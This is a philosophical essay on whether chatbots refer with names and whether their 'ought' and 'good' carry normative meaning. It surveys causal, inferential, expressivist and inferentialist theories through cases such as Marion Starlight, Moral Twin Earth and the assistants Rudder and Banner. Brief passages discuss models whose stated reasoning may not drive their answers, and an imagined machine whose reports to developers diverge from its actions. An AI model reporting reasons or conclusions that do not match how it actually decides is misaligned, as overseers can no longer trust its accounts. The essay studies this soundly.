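*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* opposes Steffen Koch, who extends Kripke's account to language models. Koch accepts that something must connect a model's use of a name with earlier uses, and argues that the model's design makes this connection, as a speaker's intention does in people. The essay replies that training treats human text only as data about which words follow which, just as someone could count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy without caring what Kant was trying to say.

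The comparison with counting is too simple, because a model that predicts each word from everything before it has to learn much more than frequencies. By the essay's own account, something like a theory of meaning emerges in the trained program. Some of the essay's evidence about how ChatGPT handles names also comes from ChatGPT's own answers, which, as the essay acknowledges, draw on published descriptions rather than on any access to its workings.

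The designer view doesn't make meaning depend on how people treat the outputs, though it does require human text. According to the essay, an accidental exact duplicate of a language model would state no truths, because nobody designed it and it learned from nobody. The view works best where designers have a definite standard in mind, as the makers of thermostats do. It is harder to apply to "ought", because developers may have no settled intention about hard cases.

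### Theories of meaning for systems unlike us

In Kripke's theory, speakers name babies and form intentions, but a neural network may do neither. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) therefore look for more abstract versions of such theories that leave out details specific to humans. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550, so her bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie wants to know what makes the number a measure of her creditworthiness. The program's original code doesn't make it one, since the same code could have predicted people's favourite films if it had been trained on other data. SmartCredit's makers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those given by human assessors.

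Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote a principle that Cappelen and Dever propose for cases like this, on which a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. The principle is stated in terms of what went into the system, not anyone's intentions or what people do with the outputs.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many names have no dominant source. Millions of men are called Muhammad, and if most of the training text is about Muhammad Ali, a chatbot telling some other Muhammad his credit score might be talking about Ali. They also point out that most effects do not represent their causes. "Ought" raises a further problem, because the dominant cause of what people write about their obligations may be their upbringing, or what they want from one another, rather than anything they are obliged to do.

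In their later paper, Cappelen and Dever consider whether an AI system might need a theory of meaning quite different from ours. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned largely from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Perhaps the meaning of its sentence "snow is white" depends on how the archive selected and stored its text. GPT-3 might even produce English sentences that express something no English speaker could say. In that case, the chatbot's "ought" would look like ours but mean something else.

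The problem with this freedom is that people could claim almost anything has a meaning. Cappelen and Dever imagine the owner of a pet rock who insists that the rock is saying it's snowing, and that rocks mean things through the position of their quartz crystals. To exclude such claims, they ask what purpose meaning serves. We use names to pass on information about distant people and things, which helps to explain why a causal chain, rather than a speaker's mistaken beliefs, should determine what a name refers to. Anyone who proposes an unfamiliar source of meaning for an AI system has to show that it serves some comparable purpose, which the position of a rock's crystals does not.

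One of their examples does involve people's treatment of outputs. They imagine an AI system that guides the global economy and whose outputs mean probability distributions over strategies in certain games. They have these meanings partly because of games that the system simulates, and partly because of how stock market indices typically react to the outputs. Those reactions consist largely of investors buying and selling. By analogy, someone could suggest that what a chatbot means by "ought" depends partly on what users do when they read it. If users treated the chatbot's "ought" as an idea worth considering, and never as a demand, the word might have a weaker meaning there than in a friend's advice.

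### What readers find in the outputs

On another view, outputs mean only what interpreters find in them. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* likens chatbot answers, as sceptics see them, to divination, in which priests found messages about the future in sheep's livers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that readers pretend, often without noticing, that a competent speaker produced the text. They call the result "ersatz meaning". It can be useful. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly will learn something from the answer if she takes "bat" to mean the animal rather than the sports equipment.

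Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not consider this real meaning. According to Lederman and Mahowald, Cappelen and Dever's book develops a theory on which text can have real meaning because of how readers would understand it.

The meaning of "You ought to tell your sister the truth" might depend on what actual readers make of it or on what competent readers would make of it. On the first view, an unread reply means nothing, so the dependence on human treatment is as strong as it could be. On the second, an unread reply has meaning, and that meaning doesn't depend on how anyone treats this particular output. It still depends on how people are ready to read English, which they learned mostly by talking to each other.

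The version that relies on actual readers also has trouble explaining how a reader could be mistaken. Suppose the user takes "the truth" to mean the truth about the ring, while her sister, reading over her shoulder, takes it to mean the truth about an affair. If readers supply the meaning, neither has misread the sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this consequence because they think there is nothing to misunderstand. Someone who thinks the chatbot gave advice will find it harder to accept.

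### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem for their own account of inherited meaning. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give facts about them without revealing who it was. The model described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had called him that before, so it cannot have inherited its reference from earlier uses.

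In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then uses those names to describe it. Here the things named did not exist until the model produced them. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to manage this, but said that establishing how reliably they do would take much more work.

If the model's words have only derived meaning, some human attitude must still supply the reference. Apart from the judgments of raters, Lederman and Mahowald consider three possibilities:

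- The creators may have had a general intention that covers new names. A precise thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its maker meant every number on the scale to count. But suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team builds the same model as a chatbot. Lederman and Mahowald find it odd to say that only the second model's "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone.
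- The user may have intended the new name to refer to whoever best fits the description. But a program could send the model random strings of words and happen to produce the same request. They think that the answer would still be about Robespierre, although no user had intended anything.
- The reader may supply the reference. They consider this the most promising answer, but it has to explain why a sentence that the wind has written in the sand is meaningless when a reader would understand it just as easily.

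These objections rely on intuitions about unusual cases, and not everyone will share them. A defender of the designer view could reply that purpose matters for thermometers too, since an identical instrument built as a stage prop would arguably not report the temperature.

The descriptions around the new name, which consist of old words, do not clearly pick out one man as its referent. Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine with Robespierre. The model's descriptions also include the claim that Starlight wrote a famous pamphlet on behalf of the third estate, and the best-known one is by the abbé Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. The reason to favour Robespierre may instead be how the model would answer further questions about Starlight.

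Lederman and Mahowald think that the simplest explanation of such behaviour is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. They appeal to interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. They argue that anyone who gives this theory some credence should become more confident that models have intentions, but they do not claim to have shown that the theory is true. Despite its name, interpretationism requires only that the explanation would be a good one, not that anyone actually interprets the system, so the model's intentions would not depend on how people treat it.

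The problem could arise for normative words too. Suppose the user asks the chatbot to invent a verb for secretly selling something that belongs to two people, and the chatbot suggests "to brackle". If it then says "You brackled, and that was wrong", no earlier human use of the verb explains what it means. The definition in familiar words probably explains it, but if the user and the chatbot argue about whether selling a shared car counts as brackling, their argument may help determine the verb's meaning.

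### Whether the outputs mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject all these sources of meaning. They argue that a sentence has a literal meaning only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions, so the chatbot's outputs are meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use ambiguous sentences to defend the claim about intentions. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that most people would still judge her statement false, because she meant the animal. Intentions also settle who "she" refers to in many sentences, and whether "Malik is quite tall" compares Malik with other five-year-olds or with everyone. They list modals, the class of words that includes "ought",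 as a similar case. "You ought to tell your sister" might mean that honesty requires it or that it would be the wisest way to avoid a quarrel.

Not every sentence is ambiguous in these ways, so they add a more general argument. Sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves, and any set of them could have infinitely many interpretations. Conventions narrow these down, but something must determine which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. They think the speaker's intention determines which dialect she is speaking. In their view, she doesn't have to think about conventions. A child can have the right intentions without being able to describe them, as long as her concepts lead her to say what she says.

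Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even these undemanding intentions because of how they work. The tokens a model processes often do not match meaningful units, and the letters "bat" have the same encoding whether the text is about animals or cricket. The same kind of network can also learn from brain scans or protein structures, and they say the network receives no indication of which kind of data it is processing.

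They use this to answer Mandelkern and Linzen. Lucy defers to the web page because she acquires a concept of Peano from it, and this concept explains her later uses of the name. If she called her aardvark Peano, a different concept would explain that use. They think a model has no such concepts, so it does not acquire a community's meaning by learning a word from that community. They add that a general intention to belong to a community would not settle whether "bat" meant the animal.

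Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The encoding of "bat" is the same for both meanings only at the start. Grindrod explains that the network then repeatedly adjusts each word's representation based on the words around it, so "bank" in a sentence about rivers ends up with a different representation from "bank" in a sentence about loans. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that different representations are still not intentions, but they can no longer say that nothing in the model distinguishes the two meanings.

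In the strongest reply to their argument, Grindrod draws on the philosopher Emma Borg to point out that people's intentions may be necessary to establish a convention without being necessary every time someone follows it. Sita's case shows that a speaker's intention can determine which of two conventional meanings a sentence has, but not that a sentence without such an intention has no meaning. If a chatbot produced "A bat is stuck in the window" with no context, we could call the sentence ambiguous between two definite meanings rather than gibberish. Similarly, its "ought" might sometimes be ambiguous between what honesty requires and what would avoid a quarrel, but the earlier conversation would often settle which meaning it had.

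Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue against inherited meaning. If people had written the same training text in a language with the grammar of English but quite different meanings, a model would have learned the same weights and produced the same outputs. They conclude that the model is not sensitive to whether its text is intelligible. But a photocopier would also have produced the same copies, and they accept that photocopies are meaningful. An externalist would expect the two models' words to differ in meaning, as "water" does on Earth and Twin Earth, even though the models are identical inside.

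### Søgaard's classification

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, classifies views by whether they attribute meaning to language models in general or to chatbots trained on feedback, and by whether that meaning is inferential (how words relate to other words) or referential (how words relate to the world). He also asks whether referential meaning has internal or external causes. He counts 16 possible positions but has seen people argue for only five. The table places the main views on his last two dimensions and adds what each implies about people's treatment of the outputs.

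| View | Kind of meaning | Source of the meaning | Role of people's treatment of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Referential | External: the community's earlier use | None, unless membership requires acceptance |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Inferential | Internal: relations between concepts | None |
| Grindrod | Referential | Mainly external: naming practices and the history of words | None, unless later replies help to settle reference |
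| *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* | Referential | External: designers' intentions and human text | None |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Referential | Both: internal states with a history of selection | Past ratings can supply the selection |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | None | None | Readers supply only ersatz meaning |

Søgaard prefers a sixth position, that language models and chatbots alike have both kinds of meaning, from both internal and external causes. This is plausible for a word like "gold", which is connected to the words "metal" and "ring" as well as to the metal itself. Whether "ought" refers to anything, and whether referring to something would be enough to make it normative, is a separate dispute.

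His classification puts feedback-trained chatbots in their own category, so it allows for the view that past ratings matter. But "external causes" can include a medieval writer's use of "ought", a developer's plans and a rater's choice, and only the rater's choice is treatment of the model's outputs. Present treatment is harder to fit into this classification, because a reader who interprets a sentence after the chatbot produces it cannot have caused that output.

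## What makes "ought" and "good" normative words

A theory that explains how a chatbot's "gold" refers to gold may not explain what makes its "ought" normative. Someone can know what gold is without caring whether she owns any. But if she concludes that she ought to do something, she has normally gone some way towards deciding to do it. Väyrynen (2022), in *Practical Commitment in Normative Discourse*, calls this the practical role of a normative judgment. He says philosophers widely agree that judgments about what is good or what we ought to do have such a role, though they dispute what exactly it is.

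If guiding decisions is part of what "ought" means, it matters whether a chatbot's "ought" guides the chatbot's own decisions, its users' or its developers'.

### Moral Twin Earth

Some philosophers hold that goodness is a natural property, part of the world scientists study. Their opponents used to object that nobody could define "good" in scientific terms. Horgan and Timmons (1996) explain in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* that the example of water suggested an answer. Water is H2O, but chemists had to discover this and could not have learned it from a definition of "water".

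The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that moral words work in the same way. On his theory, a word refers to the property that regulates people's use of it. A property regulates the use of a word when causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. These mechanisms include ways of recognising easy cases, beliefs that people pass on to one another, and deference to experts.

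Suppose people have noticed over the centuries which advice leads to misery and have stopped giving it. What helps people live well might then regulate their use of "ought". In that case, "You ought to tell your sister the truth" is true if telling her would help people live well.

Horgan and Timmons's objection is a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth, which they first published in the early 1990s. They suppose that on Earth, a consequentialist theory, under which the right action is the one with the best results, describes the property that regulates moral words. On Moral Twin Earth, people use the same words to assess actions and decide what to do, but a theory of duties describes the property that regulates those words.

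Suppose the user's sister will never find out about the ring, and the truth would only hurt her. An adviser from Earth says, "You ought not to tell her," while one from Moral Twin Earth says, "You ought to tell her." On Boyd's theory, their words refer to different properties, so they could both be right, yet they seem to disagree.

Chemists from Earth and Putnam's Twin Earth could end an argument about whether water is H2O by noticing that they were talking about different liquids. The two advisers can't end their argument this way, because even after each has learned what regulates the other's use of "ought", the user still has to decide whether to tell her sister.

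Horgan and Timmons think this kind of case may already exist on Earth. They cite Putnam's account of his dispute with Robert Nozick, who thought all government spending on welfare was morally impermissible. If different standards regulated the two men's moral words, Boyd's theory would imply they had been talking past each other.

Chatbots could produce the same problem. One company's raters might reward advice that leads to good results, while another's reward advice that respects people's duties. If the raters' choices regulate how each chatbot uses "ought", the word refers to different properties in the two chatbots' answers. Yet a user who got opposite answers from them would think at least one was wrong. Boyd could reply that both chatbots take the word from English speakers, whose use still regulates it, as it does for a person who defers to others.

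On Boyd's theory, the practical role that "ought" plays for anyone does not determine what the word refers to. How humans treat an AI system's outputs matters only if that treatment is one of the mechanisms that regulate the word's use.

### Whether the two advisers mean the same thing

*Good on Twin Earth* defends a view that the Moral Twin Earth argument threatens, but calls the argument a serious challenge. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* replies that Boyd's own theory can meet it. One way to defend Boyd is to say that a single property regulates "ought" on both planets and that at least one population has many false beliefs about that property. People have similarly held very different theories of electrons while still talking about electrons.

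Horgan and Timmons rule this out by stipulating that different properties regulate the two populations' words. But a defender of Boyd could reply that readers may not keep that stipulation in mind when they judge that the advisers disagree. If readers imagine that one population has made a moral mistake, their judgment is no evidence against Boyd.

The philosopher Jorn Sonderholm has tried to explain these intuitions away, but *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth* (2015) defends them by an inference to the best explanation. It concludes that they are a trustworthy guide to whether Boyd's theory is plausible.

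Even if the intuitions are right, disagreement does not require a shared meaning. If one friend says "Let's eat out" and another says "Let's stay in", they disagree about what to do without contradicting each other's description of anything. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson called this disagreement in attitude. The two advisers might disagree in the same way even if "ought" means different things on their planets. Their practical use of the word would then explain the disagreement without being part of the word's meaning.

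### Meaning fixed by practical role

One way to avoid Boyd's problem is to define moral words by the platitudes that everyone who understands them accepts, such as "If an action is wrong, one ought not to do it." People on both planets could accept these platitudes. Horgan and Timmons object that the platitudes have too little content to determine which actions are wrong, since many of them only connect moral words with one another. A language model could learn all of them from text and still have nothing that connects "ought" with a decision.

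The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood argues that "ought" gets its meaning from basic rules of rationality for using it, and that these rules connect the word to planning. Roughly, someone who accepts "I ought to tell my sister" is committed to planning to tell her. People on both planets can follow this rule even though they reach opposite conclusions, so they can mean the same thing by "ought" and still disagree.

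The philosopher Matti Eklund uses the term "normative role" for what Väyrynen calls practical role. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), he examines the idea that a word's normative role determines what it refers to. If it does, two words refer to the same thing whenever both guide decisions the way "ought" does, even if their users apply them to different things.

Wedgwood's rule concerns the person who makes the judgment, so the chatbot's sentence expresses a judgment of its own only if "ought" has the right role for the chatbot. The chatbot would need a state that works like a plan, and its conclusions about what it ought to do would have to bear on that state. If the user accepts the advice and plans accordingly, she follows the rule, but then the judgment is hers. The developers' plans would count only if the chatbot spoke for them, and most developers have no plan about the ring.

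"Ought" could still have this meaning in the chatbot's output if it inherited the meaning from English. Its role would then come from English speakers' practice of deciding what to do by asking what they ought to do, not from how anyone treats the chatbot's outputs.

Väyrynen doubts that practical role is part of the meaning of "ought", because people often use the word sincerely and literally without that role. A lecturer can say that he ought to finish his grading but doesn't intend to. A lawyer can tell a client that he has to report a liability without taking a view on what he should do. If the word had its practical role by convention, speakers could not drop that role so easily.

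Wedgwood can answer the lecturer's case, because a commitment is weaker than a motive. The lecturer may be committed to finishing his grading and fail to live up to that commitment, as people do with promises. The lawyer's case is harder for Wedgwood, since her remark commits her to nothing practical. Väyrynen suggests that conversational context, rather than the word's meaning, might explain why "ought" usually conveys a practical commitment. He allows that people may have essentially practical concepts, even if English has no word reserved for them.

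If Väyrynen is right, "ought" can have its ordinary meaning in the chatbot's sentence even though the chatbot doesn't use the word to decide anything. But that would not show that the chatbot judged that the user ought to tell her sister.

### Judgments as plans

Expressivists explain normative words by the state of mind a speaker expresses with them, which they hold is more like a desire or a plan than a belief about some property. The philosopher Allan Gibbard developed a version based on plans in *Thinking How to Live* (2003). On Gibbard's view, to judge that the user ought to tell her sister is, roughly, to plan to tell the sister if one is ever in the user's situation.

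The plan can be for a situation the speaker will never face. In Gibbard's example, a historian who thinks Caesar ought not to have crossed the Rubicon is planning for the case of being Caesar, in his circumstances. So the chatbot's lack of a sister doesn't rule out such a plan, but it is unclear whether the chatbot has plans at all.

Gibbard's theory explains Moral Twin Earth easily. The two advisers have incompatible plans for the user's situation, because nobody could both tell the sister and keep quiet. So they disagree, regardless of what caused them to use "ought" as they do.

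Expressivism has a well-known difficulty with sentences such as "If you ought to tell your sister, you ought to do it soon." Someone can say this without planning to tell the sister. Gibbard answers that a judgment rules out certain combinations of beliefs and plans. The conditional rules out combining a plan to tell her with a plan to put it off. Someone who accepts the conditional and then decides to tell her must, to be consistent, plan to do it soon. This explains how people can reason with "ought" even if it does not describe anything.

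According to expressivism, a model's normative sentence is the model's own judgment only if it expresses a plan the model has. Without such a plan, the output would be like a sincere-sounding promise in a play. English speakers could still use the same sentence to express a plan, and the user could make the sentence her own by adopting one.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, doubts that the usual forms of expressivism would apply even to AI systems that outperform at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of tasks, including moral reasoning. Such systems might have no emotions or desires for their moral judgments to express. The main rival theory holds that moral judgments express beliefs, and Lu thinks it has a similar problem, because the systems might have no beliefs in the human sense. Lu concludes that both theories would need revision, not that AI has refuted them.

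This argument works better against theories about emotions than against Gibbard's. Lu holds that such systems would have moral intentions, and draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intentions as parts of plans that organise action. Lu says a machine could have these intentions without feeling anything. If so, it could apparently also have the plans that Gibbard's theory needs.

Lu denies that current models have any ethics of their own, and sees what people call the ethics of an AI system as an extension of the ethics of its designers and sometimes its users. One of Lu's reasons, that models produce moral sentences by predicting tokens, is weak because a model that had worked out what to do would also produce its conclusion token by token. Lu offers better evidence by citing research that found only a weak correlation between the correctness of the steps a model writes down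 and the correctness of its final answer. This suggests that the reasons a model gives may not be what leads to its conclusion.

### What other people call good

People sometimes use normative words without making any normative judgment. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the British philosopher R. M. Hare described an "inverted commas" use of "good", in which a speaker alludes to what other people call good. For example, a teenager who hates opera may tell a tourist that the good productions are at the theatre by the river. He means the ones that opera lovers call good.

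The chatbot's advice might be like this, so that "You ought to tell your sister the truth" means something like "People would say that you ought to tell her." The practical role that mattered would then be the one "ought" has for the people whose judgments the chatbot was reporting, most of whom wrote the training text.

It is hard to tell from a conversation whether this is so. If the user asks "But ought I really?", the chatbot will probably mention the sister's share in the ring rather than what people think, which sounds like someone defending her own judgment. But the teenager could also repeat a critic's reasons for praising a production, and if he did it well, the tourist might take him for an opera lover.

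The inverted-commas reading also credits the chatbot with beliefs and intentions. The teenager believes that opera lovers admire certain productions, and he intends to convey this. A system with no beliefs or intentions would be neither reporting other people's judgments nor making its own.

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) argue in *LLMs grasp morality in concept* that a model trained on enough text has the concept of morality even before developers train it to behave well. This claim fits the inverted-commas reading well. They reason that a concept consists of relations between signs and the things they signify. The concept of fairness, for example, includes its relations to impartiality and to standards of behaviour. They also argue that the body of all text is a good model of the meanings a society shares, including its conflicts over what is fair.

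In their view, feedback from raters removes some of what the model has learned and leaves the particular values of the people who trained it. They also recommend caution about treating a model's surprising moral verdicts as errors. If a model marks "helping a friend spread fake news" as morally unproblematic, its answer may reflect a moral outlook that some people hold. On this account, how humans treat a model's outputs adds nothing to its grasp of morality and may reduce it.

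Pock and colleagues describe something close to the knowledge an anthropologist has of a community whose morals she rejects. She can say which acts its members call wrong and predict what they will say about a new case, but this knowledge doesn't affect what she decides to do. Pock and colleagues themselves say that models have no intentionality and do not prioritise one context over another. Their argument therefore gives some reason to think that models can report moral judgments, but little reason to think that they make any.

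### Two models with the same text

Two imaginary assistants, Rudder and Banner, can help distinguish what a model writes from the effects of its conclusions. Both can send messages and make payments for a user who is selling her late mother's furniture and owes her sister half the proceeds. The two models write exactly the same text in every conversation. One day each writes, "I ought to pay your sister before I pay your bills."

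In Rudder, this conclusion determines which payment the system makes. If an engineer changed it to "I may pay the bills first", Rudder would pay the bills first. In Banner, a separate program pays the oldest debts first, regardless of what Banner writes. Changing Banner's conclusion would not change its later replies either. The debt to the sister happens to be the oldest, so Banner's payment program also pays her first.

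The two differ in what would have happened if their conclusions had been different, and this difference doesn't show in their text or their behaviour that day. Each theory of "ought" implies something different about the pair.

| Theory | Rudder's "ought" | Banner's "ought" |
|---|---|---|
| Boyd: what regulates use fixes reference | It refers to whatever regulates English speakers' use, if the model belongs to their community. | It refers to the same thing on the same condition. |
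| Wedgwood: rules about planning give the meaning | It can express a judgment, because the conclusion bears on what the system does. | It can inherit its meaning from English but expresses no judgment of Banner's. |
| Gibbard: the judgment is a plan | It can express a plan, because the conclusion organises the system's actions. | It expresses no plan, though a reader could adopt one after reading it. |
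| Hare's inverted-commas use | It need not be a report of what others say, since the system acts on it. | It could be such a report, if Banner has beliefs about what people say. |

People also fail to act on their judgments, as a critic might object, but those judgments can still shape their plans. A completely paralysed woman can judge that she ought to pay her sister, although she can't pay anyone. She can still plan to ask a nurse to make the payment, and she would make it herself if she recovered. Banner's tools work, but it does no planning that its conclusion could affect.

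Banner also differs from a person who shows weakness of will. When the lecturer puts off his grading, his failure conflicts with something he has accepted, and he may feel guilty or make excuses. If the dates had been different and Banner's system had paid the bills first, there would have been no conflict within the system.

Rudder's advantage is limited. A thermostat's reading also determines what a heating system does, but few people would say that the thermostat judges that it ought to turn on the boiler. Wedgwood's rule requires the conclusion to commit the system to a plan, not just cause a payment. Rudder would come closer to meeting this rule if its conclusion shaped many different actions, changed in response to better reasons and ruled out conflicting plans. Existing models may lie between Rudder and Banner, and researchers can measure how much a model's actions differ from its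 statements.

### Whether people can supply the missing role

Banner's conclusions affect nothing inside the system, but people may act on them. Suppose the user reads that she ought to tell her sister the truth, thinks it over, and does so. The sentence has helped guide her decision. If "ought" needs only a practical role in somebody's life to be normative, her response has given it that role.

However, the role seems to belong to her judgment rather than Banner's. A woman who reads the same sentence on a greeting card may also pick up the phone, but that doesn't mean the card judges anything. Even if the chatbots have no plans, the user's response explains why the sentence works as advice for her and why opposite answers from two chatbots would look like a conflict, since she can follow only one.

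Suppose instead that the company has a clerk who, without thinking about it, makes whatever payment Banner's text says ought to come first. If an engineer changed Banner's conclusion, a different payment would follow. The clerk now links conclusion to payment, as wiring does in Rudder, so a functionalist may well say that Banner and the clerk together have the role that Rudder has on its own. That role would then depend constitutively on how humans currently treat Banner's text, and would last only as long as the clerk followed it.

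But once the clerk starts asking whether each payment is a good idea, Banner's text becomes advice to her, and her own judgment determines what happens. The more seriously she treats the text as a claim about what ought to happen, the less it resembles part of a single machine.

Developers could also give Banner the missing role through training. They might reward it when its actions match its conclusions, until the conclusions determined its actions. Banner would then be like Rudder. On Wedgwood's and Gibbard's theories, the training would cause this role but would not be part of what made Banner's judgments normative, since the role would consist in how the system now worked.

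### Whether saying what a machine means is normative

Gibbard later applied his theory to meaning. In *Meaning and Normativity* (2012), he argues that to say what someone means is to say something about what she ought to accept. If she means plus by "plus", for instance, she ought to accept "68 plus 57 is 125" when she has worked out the sum. Because the claim is about what she ought to accept rather than say aloud, it does not imply that she should never lie.

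Combined with his view of "ought", this implies that statements about meaning express plans. Roughly, someone who says that the chatbot means *ought* by "ought" is planning which sentences to accept if she were in the chatbot's position and using its words. Her statement expresses an attitude that is both semantic and normative.

If Gibbard is right, two researchers could agree about a chatbot's weights, its training and everything its users do, and still disagree about whether it means anything by its words. Their disagreement would be like one about whether the user ought to tell her sister. More measurements might change their minds, but measurements alone would not commit them to an answer. Hattiangadi and other critics deny that meaning is normative in this sense. They argue that a word's meaning determines when it applies correctly, but implies nothing about what anyone ought to do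 unless she also has a reason to apply it correctly.

On Gibbard's view, interpreters express their own plans when they say what the chatbot means, but it does not follow that its meaning depends on how people treat it. Someone who says that cruelty is wrong expresses her own attitude, but she can consistently add that cruelty would still be wrong if she approved of it. Similarly, an interpreter can say that the chatbot's "ought" means what hers does and would still mean it if nobody ever interpreted the chatbot. She can also hold that human treatment determines what the chatbot means. Gibbard's theory explains what she is doing when she takes either view, but it does not determine which she should take.

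His theory leaves open whether a chatbot can be the subject of such claims. Planning for Caesar's situation makes sense because Caesar accepted some things and rejected others. If nothing in Banner counts as accepting a sentence, it is unclear what it would mean to plan to accept one in Banner's position. An interpreter might then have to treat Banner's "ought" as she treats the word on a greeting card, by planning how to read it.

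### "Reason" and "shmeason"

The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta contrasts "reason" with an invented counterpart, "shmeason", which helps to show what it would mean for machines to have normative concepts unlike ours. Suppose shmeasons are like reasons, except that an act's wronging someone is no shmeason against it if that person will never find out. The sister's share in the ring gives the user a reason to tell her the truth about the sale, but no shmeason to do so if she would never otherwise find out.

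Suppose a machine decides everything by shmeasons. It weighs them, gives them when someone challenges it, and changes its plans when it finds better ones. It calls them "reasons" because it learned English from people, and it tells the user that she has no reason to mention the sale.

On Boyd's theory, the machine may have a different concept from ours. If shmeasons regulate its use of the word and it does not count as a member of our community, it may even have said something true. On Gibbard's theory, and on the view that normative role determines reference, the machine has our concept and disagrees with us about what counts as a reason, because its "reason" plays the same role in its decisions as ours does in our decisions. On these views, a machine could have moral opinions that we found appalling without having an alien normative concept. Lu makes the related point that a machine whose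 ethics differed greatly from ours would not prove moral relativism, because one side could be mistaken.

A machine could also have a word with a different practical role. For example, its judgments about "shmeasons" might determine what it writes in reports to its developers but have no influence on its other actions. This concept would certainly differ from ours, but it is doubtful that it would be normative. The closer the word's role is to that of "reason", the stronger the case for calling the concept normative, but also the harder it is to deny that the machine is talking about reasons.

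Defenders of alien normative concepts can reply that similar roles need not be identical. A machine that can copy itself or undo its actions might plan so differently from humans that it uses a word to guide its decisions in a way that no human word quite matches. That word could then be normative without meaning the same as "reason" or "ought".

People who met such a machine might ask whether it ought to use "reason" instead of "shmeason". By our standards it has good reason to switch, since undiscovered wrongs matter, but by its own it may have excellent shmeason not to. Eklund argues that it is hard even to ask neutrally which concept to use, because the "ought" in the question already expresses one side's concept. Developers who retrained the machine until it cared about undiscovered wrongs could change which considerations governed its decisions, but they would be using their own concept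 of a reason to judge the change an improvement.

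## Whether a machine can have concepts and commitments of its own

The machine that decides everything by shmeasons is imaginary, and the example assumes that it has concepts. Whether an existing chatbot has concepts depends on what having a concept requires, and philosophers set very different standards.

### Four standards for having a concept

On the least demanding standard, a system has the concept of a promise if it can reliably sort promises from other remarks. It would have to distinguish "I'll be there at six" said as a promise from the same words said as a guess about the traffic. Language models sort such cases well, but the standard seems too weak, since a smoke alarm sorts smoky air from clean air and nobody thinks it has the concept of smoke.

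In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) borrows an example from the British philosopher Michael Dummett to explain why being able to sort things is not enough to have a concept. Someone could learn to divide final positions in chess into wins and draws without knowing that players try to win. She would lack the concept of winning until she knew how to use this classification in playing.

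A stricter standard is mastery of the inferences a concept supports. Someone who has the concept of a promise knows that a woman who promised to repay a loan ought to repay it, that the lender can release her, and that nobody can promise to have done something yesterday. Piantadosi and Hill rely on this kind of standard when they say a model can learn meanings from text.

Gareth Evans required that a thinker be able to recombine her concepts freely. If she can think that Ana broke a promise, and can also think about Ben, she must be able to think that Ben broke one. A parrot that had learned "Ana broke a promise" as a single noise would not meet this requirement. Chatbots routinely produce new combinations of words, but Evans was concerned with thoughts, and he held that a thinker must use the same ability to think that Ana broke a promise and to think that Ben did. Whether a model does this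 depends on its internal processing as well as its outputs.

The most demanding standard is answerability. On Brandom's theory, someone who has the concept of a promise is answerable for how she uses it, so she and other people can hold one another to what they say. John Haugeland made a similar point about caring when he complained, in a line Almotahari quotes, that computers "don't give a damn". A person who cares whether something was a promise is troubled when two of her verdicts conflict, and she tries to find out which is wrong.

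Sceptics can accept that models classify things well and that their outputs usually conform to the right inferences. Their main objection is that models are not answerable. Followers of Brandom consider answerability essential because they think nothing else would make an inference correct rather than merely usual.

### Understanding without feeling

Brandom distinguishes sapience, the ability to understand and use concepts, from sentience. Sambrotta explains that sentience here means the flexible, purposeful awareness of an animal finding its way around, which is more than a thermostat's response to temperature. In *Sapience without sentience* (2026), Simonelli disputes the view, held by many philosophers, that sapience requires sentience. According to *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026), he defends an inferentialist account of understanding that would allow AI systems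 to have concepts without feeling anything.

A woman blind from birth can't pick out red things by sight. But she knows that a red shirt is coloured, that it isn't green all over and that a driver must stop at a red light, and she can correct someone who says that scarlet is not a shade of red. If inferentialism is right that having the concept of red consists mainly in mastering such inferences, she has most of the concept without ever having seen red. A model without visual input could perhaps have as much of it as she does.

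However, the woman has other experiences, and traffic lights matter to her when she crosses the road. The example shows that a thinker can do without one kind of experience, but showing that she could do without all of them would take a further argument.

"Ought" depends less on perception than "red" does. But if Wedgwood is right that the rules for "ought" connect it to planning, a system that only wrote about obligations would have an incomplete grasp of the concept, even if it argued well.

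### Arguments from what models lack

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) make the stronger claim that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, for example that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then add assumptions about how mental capacities go together, such as that whoever answers a question has beliefs and whoever acts has intentions. From these they argue that ChatGPT has a full set of mental states, without relying on a theory of how the model works.

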